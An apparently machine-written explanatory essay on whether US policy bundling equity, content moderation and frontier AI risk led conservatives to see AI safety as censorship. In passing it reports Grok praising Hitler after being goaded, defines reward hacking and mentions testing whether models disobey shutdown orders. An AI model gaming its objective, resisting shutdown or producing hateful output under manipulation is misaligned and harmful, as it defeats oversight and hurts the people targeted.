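# Did the Biden administration's joining of equity, content harms and frontier risk lead conservatives to equate AI safety with censorship?

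## Three kinds of concern about AI and one word for them

"AI safety" usually means work on preventing harm from artificial intelligence, but people disagree about which harms it covers. In the narrow sense, it means work to prevent very capable systems from helping to cause mass deaths or escaping human control. In the broad sense, it covers any harm from AI, including discrimination and offensive output. Between 2022 and early 2025, the Biden administration and the leading AI companies often handled all of these matters in the same documents and teams. During those years, many American conservatives came to treat "AI safety" as a polite name for censorship.

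People involved in the debate disagree about who is to blame for the confusion over the term "AI safety". In *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, Albergotti (March 2024) reported a worry, raised at a meeting of the committee that advises the White House on AI, that the term might become a synonym for "woke AI", the conservative label for systems built to express progressive views. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned of extinction from AI for more than a decade, told Albergotti that extinction and unfair bank loans are different problems and need different names. Alondra Nelson, who led the work on the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), replied that the broad meaning was the original one. A founding research director of Britain's AI Safety Institute instead blames the Trump administration and technology interests, arguing in *“Alignment”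 and “Safety”, part one* that they seized on the confusion to dismiss widely held fears.

### Equity, content and frontier risk

Equity provisions are rules or guidance meant to stop AI from discriminating or to advance disadvantaged groups. The standard example is a hiring tool that was trained on a company's mostly male employees and marked down any résumé containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". The White House's *Algorithmic discrimination protections*, a chapter of the AI Bill of Rights, describes the case and cites a 2018 Reuters story that names the company as Amazon. Courts are still hearing such disputes. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reported that in May 2025 a federal judge allowed a nationwide claim to proceed against the company Workday, whose screening software allegedly discriminated against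 applicants aged 40 or over.

The two halves of that definition are politically quite different. A ban on discrimination mostly restates existing law, but in its chapter the White House also asked designers to "ensure equity for underserved communities" where no specific legal protection clearly applied.

Content harms, such as hate speech, misinformation and deepfakes, come from what an AI system says or shows. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Adolf Hitler and recommended "a second Holocaust" after neo-Nazi accounts goaded it, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). *Musk's Grok chatbot at the center of antisemitic scandal* (Burke, 2025) reported that the company began removing the posts. The damage lies in the words or images themselves, so the remedy is to change what the system will say or show.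 The charge of censorship therefore fits content harms more naturally than the other two kinds of concern.

Frontier risk, also called catastrophic risk, is the risk that the most capable models escape human control or help cause mass harm through biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or large cyberattacks. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that it had blocked scientists who were using its Claude models "in ways that could support biological weapons development" (quoted in CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development*, 2026). The company described five such cases. Gounder (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic report* that no law required the company to act.

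These concerns overlap. A chatbot's refusal to explain how to build a pathogen is also a limit on what it will say, and Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (2024) put bioweapon instructions and wrong labels for toxic mushrooms in one category of harmful information. Developers can also pursue equity by changing content. In early 2024, Google's Gemini added ethnic variety to its images and drew America's founding fathers as Black. Still, the three concerns call for different skills. Finding a biased hiring tool requires a statistical comparison between groups, policing slurs requires judgment about speech, and checking whether a model can help make a pathogen requires biologists.

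### Two research communities

AI ethics is the research field concerned with accountability and with present harms of AI, such as bias and surveillance. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, trace it to studies of algorithmic bias, to critical theory and to the social study of science and technology. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) says the field gained momentum once systems in everyday use began to do visible, documented harm. The field's two main conferences, FAccT and AIES, both date from 2018.

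Narrow AI safety began with philosophical arguments about machines more capable than people. Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that such a machine could pursue goals at odds with human survival. Roytburg and Miller (2025) write in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* that the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* then turned this worry into an engineering agenda. Its five problems included reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing the job the score was meant to measure, and scalable oversight, which means supervising systems whose work people cannot easily check. The field's central term is alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend.

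Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to use evidence and calculation to work out how money and careers can do the most good. Many came to rank human extinction among the most important problems, and the movement gave narrow AI safety much of its moral outlook and many of its people. In a 2024 ethnography of the community, summarised in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), Ahmed and colleagues described close-knit networks that met on forums and forecasting sites, relied heavily on trust and reputation, and had an outsized influence on policy.

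The two fields also explained failure differently. Safety researchers tended to attribute it to badly specified objectives, while ethics researchers attributed it to existing social inequities that AI systems reproduced. Ethics researchers therefore asked whose values an "aligned" system would serve. Conservatives later asked the same question from the opposite political side, and saw alignment as the imposition of particular values.

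Relations between the AI ethics and AI safety communities were poor before the public had heard of either field. In November 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, newly on leave to work on safety at OpenAI, said in a talk that the two communities "despise each other". Häggström (2024) recounts the talk in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, and notes that Aaronson admitted to having thought, only months earlier, that the two names were more or less synonyms. If someone with his background could confuse the fields in 2022, outsiders could make the same mistake in good faith.

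The dispute intensified in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit long focused on existential risk, published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed. Ethics researchers objected that the letter focused on speculation and ignored harm that AI companies were already causing. Bristow and colleagues collected the complaints on each side. Ethics researchers accused the safety community of elitism, of overlooking minorities, and of hijacking the attention of regulators and funders. Safety researchers replied that their critics dismissed the danger with insults instead of arguments, and some belittled work on bias as "pet issues". Häggström, who sympathizes with the safety side, expected to find both sides equally at fault but concluded that calls for the other side to be quiet came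 overwhelmingly from the ethics side. The fear behind those calls, that safety would draw attention and resources away from ethics, may have been mistaken. One review that Häggström cites found that AI ethics gained both during the rest of 2023, though it could not isolate the cause.

Two large studies have since measured how separate the two fields are. Roytburg and Miller sorted 6,442 papers from twelve conferences, published between 2020 and 2025, by their keywords and mapped who wrote with whom. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed inside one community, and that 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two. The fields still overlapped, since about half of the researchers with two or more papers had used keywords from both. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, had a language model grade 3,555 papers on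 how far each dealt with the other field. They classed 95.4% as disengaged and only 32 papers as attempts to discredit the other side. So the open hostility appeared mainly in letters, interviews and social media, while researchers mostly ignored the other field in their papers. A congressional aide who searched the research literature in 2023 for how the fields were related would have found very little.

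Not every researcher belonged to a camp. Bristow and colleagues stress that people in both camps doubted the companies' commitment to responsibility and supported many of the same regulations.

### How the word widened

People worried about extinction were the first to broaden the term "AI safety". *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* says they adopted it around 2015 to make their concern respectable by associating it with ordinary engineering problems, such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. This worked well enough that some of them later popularised "AI existential safety" to recover the narrow meaning. The broader meaning included the reliability of machines but not bias or surveillance. Albergotti found that people working on those subjects had, until recently, seen themselves as being in separate fields.

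OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. *AI safety* (Nerlich, 2024) found, in a search of the Nexis news database, that English-language coverage of "AI safety" rose sharply soon afterwards. Companies now had a product that could defame, insult and mislead in front of millions of people. "Safety" was already an established word for the remedy, because internet platforms had "trust and safety" departments that wrote and enforced rules on what users could post. Axios reporters wrote that the term first referred to extinction, then added biased decisions about loans and jobs, and then the "guardrails" that keep a chatbot from spreading lies and hate. They wrote that people on the right came to see overzealous guardrails as proof that the big companies' AI was "woke".

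Nelson disputes this order of events and counts academic work on safe algorithms and the platforms' trust and safety teams among the field's origins. In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) start from safety engineering, the discipline behind standards for cars and industrial equipment, where "safe" means free of unacceptable risk to health, property or the environment. Systemic injustice and human extinction are both later additions to that meaning. On this evidence, neither community has much claim to the word, and the argument that one took it from the other is weaker than both suppose.

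Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, calls safety a "boundary object", a notion that lets groups cooperate without agreeing on what it means. But one label can then cover incompatible tests. Wang gives the example of SB 1047, a California bill aimed at mass casualties and very large financial damage. A model could meet the bill's requirements and fail those of the AI Bill of Rights, or the reverse.

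### Main events

- 4 October 2022: The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy publishes the AI Bill of Rights.
- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute calls for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.
- 30 October 2023: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on AI.
- November 2023: Britain hosts the first AI safety summit and sets up its AI Safety Institute; the United States announces its own (AISI), at the standards agency NIST.
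- February 2024: AISI starts work; Gemini's pictures of Black founding fathers cause an outcry.
- May 2024: South Korea and Britain host a second summit in Seoul.
- September 2024: California's governor vetoes SB 1047.
- 20 January 2025: President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110.
- January 2025: A further Trump order, in the Federal Register (2025), directs officials to review everything done under the revoked one.
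- February 2025: Britain renames its institute the AI Security Institute.
- June 2025: AISI becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).
- July 2025: Grok posts praise of Hitler; later that month President Trump signs an order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government".
- 11 December 2025: President Trump signs Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*.
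- July 2026: The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) criticises a new Trump order on AI for omitting civil rights and equity.
- 10 September 2026: Anthropic discloses the five blocked biology cases.

### Grades of bundling

Bundling means handling equity, content harms and frontier risk together, and it comes in different strengths.

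The weakest way of joining these concerns is to put them in the same document. Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), lists eight principles. Safety and security come first, with biotechnology and cybersecurity among the named dangers, and equity and civil rights come fourth. Governments often put unrelated matters in one document, and readers can still consider them separately.

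A shared legal instrument or test links two concerns more closely, because a developer cannot satisfy one without addressing the other. The same order defines red-teaming (structured testing that tries to make a system fail) as a search for flaws "such as harmful or discriminatory outputs" and for risks of misuse. The AI Bill of Rights made assessing equity a core part of the consultation in a system's safety review. Such wording permits a joint test, but it is not evidence that agencies ran one.

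The strongest grade is a shared purpose, where officials or companies pursue frontier-risk work to advance equity or control speech, or treat all of it as one project with one goal. Shared wording is poor evidence of that. A statement of intent would be better evidence, as would a decision on weapons risk that makes sense only as a way of policing opinions.

The same scale applies inside companies. Putting people who do different jobs in one department is similar to a shared document. Using one policy or one round of training to govern both slurs and pathogens is closer to a shared test.

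### Meanings of "invited"

Conflation is the mistake of treating work on frontier risk as if it were content moderation or equity policy. The claim that bundling "invited" conflation can mean that bundling made conflation possible, caused it, or justified it.

Showing that bundling made conflation possible only requires finding texts that an ordinary reader could misread. This is easy to do, since almost any document that covers more than one kind of concern qualifies.

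Joining these concerns led conservatives to equate AI safety with censorship only if fewer would have done so had the White House issued one order on weapons and another on discrimination. The texts don't show whether this is true. The answer depends on what the critics had read, when they began to object, what else had made them suspicious, such as earlier fights over social media moderation, and whether the hostility faded once officials began to handle frontier risk separately.

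Justification concerns whether a careful person with the same documents would have reached the critics' conclusion. This is a separate question from what caused the critics to believe it. A clumsy title may cause a false belief without justifying it, and a critic who picked up the belief from a podcast and never read the order may hold a view that the order would have supported.

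## The view that separate agendas really were merged

Two groups that agree on little else believe that officials and companies merged separate agendas under the name "AI safety". One group opposes most regulation of AI and regards talk of human extinction as a delusion or a pretext. The other fears extinction above all and thinks the merger endangered efforts to prevent it. Both say that conservatives who took "AI safety" to mean censorship were reacting to a real merger.

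### Opponents of regulation

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) gave the fullest early statement of this view in *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay his firm published on 6 June 2023. He discussed five fears about AI, and treated the fear that AI will kill everyone as separate from the fear that its output will ruin society. He wrote that worry about hate speech and misinformation was the newer concern, and that it "branched off from and somewhat took over" the movement against extinction. As evidence, he said that people afraid of extinction had called their subject "AI safety", while people afraid of social harm now used the term "AI alignment". Some of the first group were so frustrated that they proposed renaming their cause "AI notkilleveryoneism".

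Andreessen's history is partly wrong. "Alignment" was the extinction-focused researchers' own term, and research on bias couldn't have branched off from their movement because it was never part of it. But he was right about the frustration, and that people with two different worries were now competing for the same words.

His case against controls on output doesn't depend on the history. He accepted that every platform must restrict some speech, such as child pornography and incitement to violence. But he argued that once a company has a framework for restricting speech, even if it covers only terrible material, officials and pressure groups keep demanding that it cover more. He had watched this happen in social media for a decade. He thought the same people were now bringing the same concerns to AI, where the stakes were much higher because AI would probably become "the control layer for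 everything in the world". James Czerniawski (2024) of Americans for Prosperity, a group that campaigns for smaller government, gave another reason to worry more about AI than about social media. A platform removes a post after publication, whereas a restricted AI system may never produce the words.

Andreessen's reasoning that frameworks for restricting output grow would also apply to a rule against explaining how to make a pathogen, though he did not draw that conclusion. Someone who accepts it has grounds to distrust even the most defensible refusals. Suspicion of rules on content harms could therefore spread to rules on weapons without anyone confusing the two.

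But he overstated how reliably such frameworks grow. He called the slippery slope "an inevitability" but allowed for exceptions. In *‘Don’t let the thought police suppress A.I.,’ argues Marc Andreessen*, Gordon (2023) identified these as Twitter and Substack. Twitter had undone many of its moderation decisions after Elon Musk bought it, so an owner can shrink such a framework. Andreessen was predicting AI's future from the history of social media, and Gordon noted that he gave no specific example of an AI company's censorship going too far. In notes on Andreessen's essay, the writer Alan Jacobs objected that if the abuse of a rule were a reason not to have it, we could have no laws. Jacobs also doubted that the people worried about AI were the people who wanted speech codes, and pointed out that Yudkowsky "ain't exactly woke".

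By March 2024, a few weeks after the outcry over Gemini's pictures, the complaint had become an accusation of bad faith. Mike Solana, a vice president at the venture firm Founders Fund and a frequent critic of content moderation, told Albergotti there was a "purposeful confusion of terms". He thought it obvious that preventing human extinction differs from deciding how many women in headscarves should appear in pictures of car mechanics. He said the confusion helped people who were obsessed with diversity, equity and inclusion and good at working bureaucracies.

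A month later, The Federalist's *Biden's AI Executive Order Embraces Radical Ideology Over Innovation* instead gave effective altruists the leading role. It responded to the appointment of Paul Christiano, a researcher whom it called a leader of effective altruism, as head of AI safety at AISI. Americans for Prosperity quoted the article's closing passage and attributed it to Brian Chau, who ran the advocacy group Alliance for the Future. Chau argued that effective altruists held together "a coalition of leftist issues groups" inside the administration, each trying to gain power over AI, and that the practical result was political censorship. His most alarming example was a draft bill from another group, the Center for AI Policy, that would have let a new federal agency seize frontier models or halt their development in an emergency. Those sweeping powers concerned dangerous systems, so Chau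 relied on the supposed coalition to connect them to censorship.

### Warnings from people who fear frontier risk

In 2022, before ChatGPT was released, some people who worked on frontier risk warned in their own online discussions that companies' content filters were ruining the reputation of their field. Developers of image generators were blocking nudity or the faces of real people and calling this safety, and users who resented the blocks concluded that AI safety meant prudishness or political control. The same people warned that centrists, conservatives and libertarians who already distrusted the big technology companies might come to see research on extinction risk as a way to automate partisan censorship. They proposed using separate names for separate kinds of work and having companies admit when a filter existed to protect them from lawsuits.

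Others in those discussions were unconvinced, because they thought a handful of hostile Twitter posts were weak evidence of public opinion and that the quarrel between AI safety and AI ethics went far beyond filters. Their objection was reasonable in 2022, but it is less persuasive now that the hostility has appeared in national politics.

On 5 March 2024 the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, which advises the White House, held a public meeting mainly to examine the concept of "AI safety", according to its agenda (NAIAC, 2024). The attendee who feared that the term would become a synonym for "woke AI" told Albergotti that the broad definition combined content moderation, which is inherently political, with preventing bioweapons, which is not. Anthony Aguirre, executive director of the Future of Life Institute, wanted people to name their specific concern, such as deepfakes.

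Yudkowsky went further and suggested a motive. He told Albergotti that most people working on AI bias had been scornful of extinction risk, and he guessed that they were trying to broaden the meaning of every term for efforts to prevent extinction in order to kill those efforts.

The available evidence gives little support to the guess that people planned to capture the word "safety". In November 2023 Chen, the policy director of Data & Society, a research institute concerned with the social effects of technology, warned his own side against using the word. In *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, Chen (2023) objected that Vice President Kamala Harris had anchored policy to "safe AI", even though she had defined it broadly enough to include harm to individuals and communities. One dissenter doesn't rule out a plan by others, but people trying to capture the word would probably have welcomed her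 definition.

The advisory committee broadened the term openly. NAIAC's *Findings & Recommendations* (2024), published two months after the meeting, declared that "AI safety is expansive", listed bias and discrimination beside chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear catastrophes, and urged AISI to take the same view. Five months earlier, NAIAC's *Recommendation* (2023) had tied the institute's success to American leadership in measuring AI's effects on people, with a focus on "historically marginalized communities". The committee's members included a co-founder of Anthropic and executives from Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Solana was therefore right that some of the joining was deliberate, but it looks much more like a policy he disliked than a trick, because the committee published its reasoning that safety engineers in other fields also study institutions and social effects.

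The critics also disagree about who did the merging. Andreessen says people worried about social harm overran the people worried about extinction. Chau said the extinction camp organised everyone else, and Yudkowsky suspected the bias researchers of sabotage. Each critic blames his chief opponents. Together, their accounts support only the claim they share, that distinct kinds of work ended up under one name.

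Some critics sympathetic to AI safety think the problem was more than a shared label. Max Winga works on public messaging at ControlAI, which wants governments to ban the development of superintelligent AI. He recently conceded that restricting what AI systems say "is indeed a real phenomena". He complained that much of the field's attention had gone into stopping models from saying bad words, which in his view has almost nothing to do with preventing extinction. If he is right, better labels would not have been enough, because some of the work called safety was what conservatives objected to.

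### The workplace-safety comparison

Albergotti made a practical case for separation by comparing AI safety with the work of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which exists to protect American workers from physical harm. He asked readers to imagine that OSHA also had to prevent discrimination at work, retrain people who had lost their jobs, make sure every product a business sold was safe, and cut carbon emissions. Each task is worthwhile, but few people would give them all to one agency. He thought something similar was happening to AI safety, and wrote that AISI's mandate ranged from nuclear weapons to privacy to workforce skills.

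The comparison supports two claims. The first is that no agency or profession has the capacity to handle every effect of a technology. This seems right, and it doesn't depend on party politics. But it is a weaker objection to a large document that gives different jobs to different agencies, since such a document doesn't ask any one of them to do everything.

Albergotti also claimed that lumping the tasks together exposes all of them to "toxic political discourse". OSHA is an awkward example for him because it has the narrow remit he recommended and has been in partisan fights anyway. In January 2022 the Supreme Court blocked its rule that large employers must have their workers vaccinated against Covid or tested for it. A narrow remit removes some reasons for hostility, but an agency that tells businesses what to do will still make enemies.

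### How hostility was supposed to spread

Most of these critics rely on an argument that looks like this when its steps are written out:

1. Preventing discrimination, policing harmful content and preventing catastrophe are different tasks.
2. Officials and companies put them under one name, and sometimes in the same hands.
3. Content rules and equity were already partisan issues.
4. People who dislike one part of a package come to distrust the rest.

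Therefore, hostility to content rules and equity would spread to work on frontier risk.

The first step mostly holds. NAIAC offered a good counterexample, a self-driving car that fails to recognise pedestrians with darker skin, which is both biased and physically dangerous. But such cases don't show that loan decisions and pathogens pose similar problems. The committee's advice is decent evidence for the second step, at least as a statement of what influential people wanted. Few people on either side dispute the third.

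The argument depends most on its fourth step, which the critics tend to assume. The best evidence for that step is what Chau asked for after the election of November 2024. In The Blaze's *Trump's AI vision*, he described Executive Order 14110 as having sections on equity, climate change and "hypothetical existential risks", and urged Trump to ban the order's "AI safety" goals along with those for equity, climate and "algorithmic justice". He also complained that AISI had audited models from OpenAI and Anthropic without disclosing what changes it recommended, or how they might have affected the models' political bias. He had no evidence that the audits touched on politics. But AISI's advisers had told it to consider social harms, so it could not easily dismiss the question as absurd, the way an institute that tested only for weapons and cyberattacks could have.

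The distrust was neither universal on the right nor permanent. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes a growing movement of AI sceptics that includes parts of Trump's base. Peyton Hornberger of the Alliance for Secure AI, a nonprofit that favours a cautious approach, told Transformer that the movement had "two big buckets" of concerns, acute harms and existential threats. The acute harms include chatbots that exploit children or worsen mental illness. Conservatives have joined this movement, so combining present harms with catastrophic ones doesn't seem to repel them in itself. They objected to combining frontier risk with equity and rules about speech, which is a narrower complaint than the one Aguirre and Yudkowsky made about broad definitions in general.

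### The order as cause or as confirmation

The friendly critics correctly predicted the backlash, but that doesn't show that the merger caused it. Conservatives could have turned against AI safety because of the fights over social media, because they dislike regulation, or because investors with money at stake persuaded them.

The dates count against the simplest version of the merger theory. Andreessen published his essay almost five months before Biden signed Executive Order 14110, so the order cannot have given him the idea. The AI Bill of Rights was then eight months old and could have influenced him, but he did not mention it. Shin (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*, reported his explanation that a "hysterical freakout has arrived in Washington". Gordon recalled that Musk had already complained about "training A.I. to be woke". The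 warnings of 2022 were about commercial products, and companies were calling content filters a safety measure before the AI Bill of Rights appeared. If bundling started the suspicion, the companies probably contributed more to it than the White House did.

Defenders of the theory can reply that the order only had to confirm the suspicion, not create it. *AI safety can’t afford a second cause*, a recent post on LessWrong, a forum popular with safety researchers, uses climate change to show how this might work. In its account, fossil-fuel interests spent decades planting the idea that climate policy was a left-wing project. Activists then took up every other progressive cause, and Republicans who might have been persuaded decided that the suspicion was correct. The post is about activists' stray opinions rather than government documents, but an official text that puts equity beside weapons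 could have the same effect on a wary reader, and probably a stronger one.

The early reaction to the order fits this account. The Federalist's *Biden’s AI Executive Order Accelerates Leftist Domination Of New Technology* (2023), published a week after Biden signed the order, described the reporting and testing rules for powerful models fairly calmly, and even allowed that a slower approach to AI might be advisable. It singled out the section on equity and civil rights as the most notable, and concluded from the instructions there to prevent discrimination that Washington would force companies to build critical race theory into their models. The instructions do not support that conclusion, but the article also said the government had been working towards this for years, which suggests that the order seemed to confirm an old suspicion.

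The same article quoted Jon Schweppe, policy director of the American Principles Project, a conservative group. Schweppe wanted technology companies to be "very cautious" and did not think that stifling innovation should be the main concern. He objected to putting bureaucrats with a political agenda in charge at a time when, he thought, many progressives regarded the censorship of bad ideas as the highest good. He already agreed with much of the case for caution, which made him the kind of ally the friendly critics were afraid of losing.

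Would a separate order on weapons and loss of control have won him over? Perhaps in part, since it would have given officials less room to police ideas. But the same officials would have run it, and Schweppe did not want a "Bureau of Artificial Intelligence" of any kind. He wanted Congress to make developers liable for what they built. The LessWrong post has a related difficulty for the merger theory. It also blames the polarisation of climate policy on the remedies, because regulation and international coordination already sounded left-wing, and frontier risk calls for many of the same remedies. (One commenter thought the whole climate story too simple, noting that almost half of the prospective voters of Reform UK, a right-wing party, supported climate action.)

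Separate documents would have taken away one of Andreessen's arguments, but he would still have been opposed. He dismissed the fear of extinction as the creed of a "cult". He agreed that AI would make it easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments to do harm, but he thought existing criminal law and defensive uses of AI could deal with that without new laws. The merger can therefore explain the loss of people like Schweppe much better than it explains the hostility of people like Andreessen, who had the larger audience.

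Combining the agendas also did damage regardless of what anyone believed. In January 2025, Trump ordered a review of Biden's AI measures and demanded systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas" (Fortune, 2025). Because Biden's order had covered weapons as well as equity, the measures on weapons came under review too.

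## The view that conservatives erased a real distinction

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replied to Andreessen's essay the same month in *Contra Marc Andreessen on AI* (June 2023). He complained that Andreessen described people who worry about controlling AI as cultists, questioned their motives, and conflated their concerns with those of "trust and safety" staff. Patel did not defend rules on content, and he agreed that people exaggerate the danger from misinformation and that careless regulation would probably do more harm than good. He objected that Andreessen hardly engaged with the possibility that people will fail to control models as capable as themselves.

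"Conflated" is a little unfair, because Andreessen distinguished between the two fears. But Patel had a point, because Andreessen wrote as if the people who held them belonged to one movement.

### Who holds the view

Later advocates of AI safety have mostly admitted that their own side helped to cause the confusion. *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* criticises the Trump administration but concedes that racial and gender bias were major targets of early safety work on language models, which made the field easier to attack. AE Studio does alignment research and pitches it to Republican lawmakers. After the 2024 election, it wrote in *Making a conservative case for alignment* (2024) that the left had too often conflated existential risk with bias, and that the right was in danger of dismissing every safety concern as "woke AI" posturing.

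Some conservatives treat political bias in AI and the risk of human extinction as separate problems. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller (2025), in *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week*, described telling an audience of nationalists and Christians that superintelligent AI could exterminate humanity, which he considers well above 50% likely. In the same talk he predicted that AI tutors would teach children "Bay Area leftist, secular, globalist, transhumanist values". He did not treat either concern as a cover for the other. Another speaker at the conference dealt with AI censorship. Miller said that people who dismissed the extinction risk usually told him it was too speculative or too distant, which is a different objection from calling it censorship.

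Many opponents of the campaign against "woke AI" do not claim that conservatives erased a real distinction. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, attacked President Trump's order of July 2025 because it would discourage companies from reducing bias. It argued that biased models are less accurate, and gave the example of policing software that learns from arrest records and sends officers back to neighbourhoods they already overpoliced. Brookings' *Trump’s executive orders politicize AI* (2025) objected that the order's vague test of "ideological bias" threatens free speech. Neither argued that conservatives had mistaken weapons testing for content moderation. They were defending the equity work itself, and their objections do not depend on whether frontier risk is real.

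The philosopher Michael Gregory comes closer to this view. In *From oversight to coercion* (Miami Herald, 2026), he argued that labeling basic protections "woke" made them politically damaging for companies to keep. But he discussed both civil rights safeguards and Anthropic's ban on autonomous weapons as parts of safety, so he was not defending the distinction either.

### A difference in kind

The main argument for the distinction is that frontier-risk work measures what a model can do. To find out whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, testers give it the problems an attacker would have to solve, and biologists grade the answers. Testers may also compare people who use the model with people who have only a search engine. The results should be the same whether the testers vote Republican or Democratic, and getting them doesn't require changing what the model says about immigration,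 sex or vaccines. The same is true of testing whether a model will disobey an instruction to shut down.

The distinction is harder to defend once a company acts on a test result, because companies usually respond by making the model refuse, which restricts output. But the refusal only withholds instructions. The user can still use the model to argue that the government should deregulate pathogen research or abolish the agency that tests AI. Critics of censorship have seldom been concerned with instructions for making nerve gas. Companies can also respond without restricting output, such as by guarding a model against theft. Andreessen's worry that limits on output tend to spread still applies to refusals, so the distinction is clearest for testing and security.

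The Regulatory Review's *Focusing AI Governance on Qualitative Capability Leaps* offered another reason for the separation, arguing that governance should focus on novel threats rather than familiar risks. Discrimination law already applies to an employer who discriminates by software, but older law gives little guidance on a model that can help an amateur make a weapon. Someone who thinks both problems are serious can still accept this argument, because it is about priorities.

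The conservative Washington Examiner's *On AI, let’s not replicate the gain-of-function failures* (2026) compared frontier AI to experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, a sore subject on the right since the Covid pandemic. It supported giving the Trump administration more visibility into AI companies. Someone who sees AI risk this way can take it seriously without thinking about speech codes.

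### Different people, methods and money

The researchers were also largely different people. Only 609 of the 6,442 papers Roytburg and Miller examined used keywords from both fields. Safety researchers often treat alignment as a property they can check with benchmarks and red-teaming, while ethics researchers favour regulation, institutional reform and giving affected people a part in design. Engineers complain that a call for "justice" is often too vague to build into a model.

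The two sides hardly behaved like allies. For example, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, a newsletter critical of the AI industry, attacked press coverage of a report on AI-enabled weapons because the reporter had shown no scepticism of "the doomerist viewpoint" and had passed over "urgent, actual harms". The people who wrote the report had spent years looking for a part of the US government that would listen to them. This quarrel is hard to reconcile with Chau's picture of effective altruists holding a coalition of left-wing groups together.

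The evidence about funding is weaker. AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies the social effects of automated decisions, pointed out that OpenAI has offered grants since 2023 for research on aligning superhuman AI. That money is separate, but it came from a company that also paid for ChatGPT's content filters. A conservative who disliked a chatbot's answers had used a product that combined both kinds of work under one brand. The fact that researchers worked separately shows that the distinction was real, but not that an ordinary customer could see it.

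### Who gained from the confusion

Investors in AI had money at stake. In August 2024 Andreessen Horowitz, the venture firm Andreessen co-founded, sent a letter opposing SB 1047, the California bill on catastrophic harm. The firm, which described itself as an AI investor with over $35 billion in committed capital, called the bill's aim of protecting Californians' security "laudable" but said the bill would hinder innovation. Such a firm benefits if voters associate rules on frontier risk with something they already hate.

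The fight over SB 1047 also produced well-documented falsehoods. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill*, Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups, promoted the idea that software developers could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their product. The threat of prison came from perjury law, which applies only to people who wilfully state as true what they know to be false. *Lies and deception* accused Andreessen Horowitz of building its campaign on "misleading claims and outright lies". One of the two false claims it singled out was about what the bill required developers to prove about their models. *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story* also said the firm had been dishonest, but described it as only one of several major opponents and perhaps not the most influential.

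These falsehoods concerned prison and what developers would have to prove, however, and not censorship. They show that interested parties would misdescribe a bill aimed at catastrophe even when equity and content were not the issue, which counts against the idea that bundling was needed to provoke such attacks. They don't show that the same parties invented the link between safety and censorship. A financial motive explains why someone would welcome a false story. It can't establish that they told it, or knew it was false. (AE Studio has a motive too, since it was asking the government to fund the kind of research it does.)

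### What a reader could tell apart

*Beyond Safetyism*, a conservative essay published in American Affairs in 2025, separates the fears of the Biden years into "existential risk", "equity risk" and "employment risk", and gives a different reason for distrusting each. In its account, warnings of extinction sounded like climate activism and science fiction. Equity was the most off-putting, because its supporters seemed determined to write "woke priorities" into the technology. Economists could not agree about the effect on jobs.

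But the essay also shows that seeing the difference may change little. It set all three fears aside as too speculative and proposed that conservatives focus on what chatbots do to education, truth, emotional life and moral responsibility. It also held that Biden's order "could not but be interpreted" as more of the timidity that conservatives had resented during the pandemic. On this account, many readers objected to the caution throughout the document, so clearer section headings would not have helped much.

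### Lying, indifference and honest error

The accusation that conservatives "erased" the distinction can mean that they lied, that they did not care whether what they said was true, or that they believed a convenient mistake. Each of these claims requires different evidence.

A speaker lied only if they understood the difference and denied it to mislead people. The best proof would be a private message or a colleague's testimony. The next best would be evidence that the speaker correctly described a particular weapons measure and later told the public that the same measure policed opinions. California's standard for perjury is a good test. A remark such as "AI safety is censorship" would not meet it, because the speaker may have meant safety in the broad sense.

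Accusations of bad faith often don't meet this standard. In *The Real AI Risk Isn't Regulation, It's Strategic Blindness*, a conservative's case for examining the most consequential AI systems, Schweickhardt (2026) called it "disingenuous" to say that any review is the first step toward a crackdown. Some people who say so may well be insincere. But Andreessen had watched content rules grow for a decade, and he could have sincerely believed that review would lead to a crackdown even if he was wrong.

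An indifferent speaker wants an effect and doesn't care whether the description is true, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit. The signs would be that the speaker makes the same accusation against measures with quite different contents and doesn't change it after being corrected. The most suggestive example is a manifesto that Andreessen published in October 2023. According to Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023), he listed "existential risk", "trust and safety" and "tech ethics", along with "sustainability" and "de-growth", as names for one "demoralization campaign" that had lasted six decades. Four months earlier, he had discussed extinction and harmful output separately.

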